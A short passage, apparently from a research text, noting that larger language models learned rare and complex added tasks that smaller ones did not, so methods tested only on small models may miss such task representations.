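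Larger models may also contain task representations that smaller ones lack. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) added new tasks to the training data of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks, and their hidden states contained more of the tasks' features. A method tested only on small models may therefore not have been tested on representations of such tasks.
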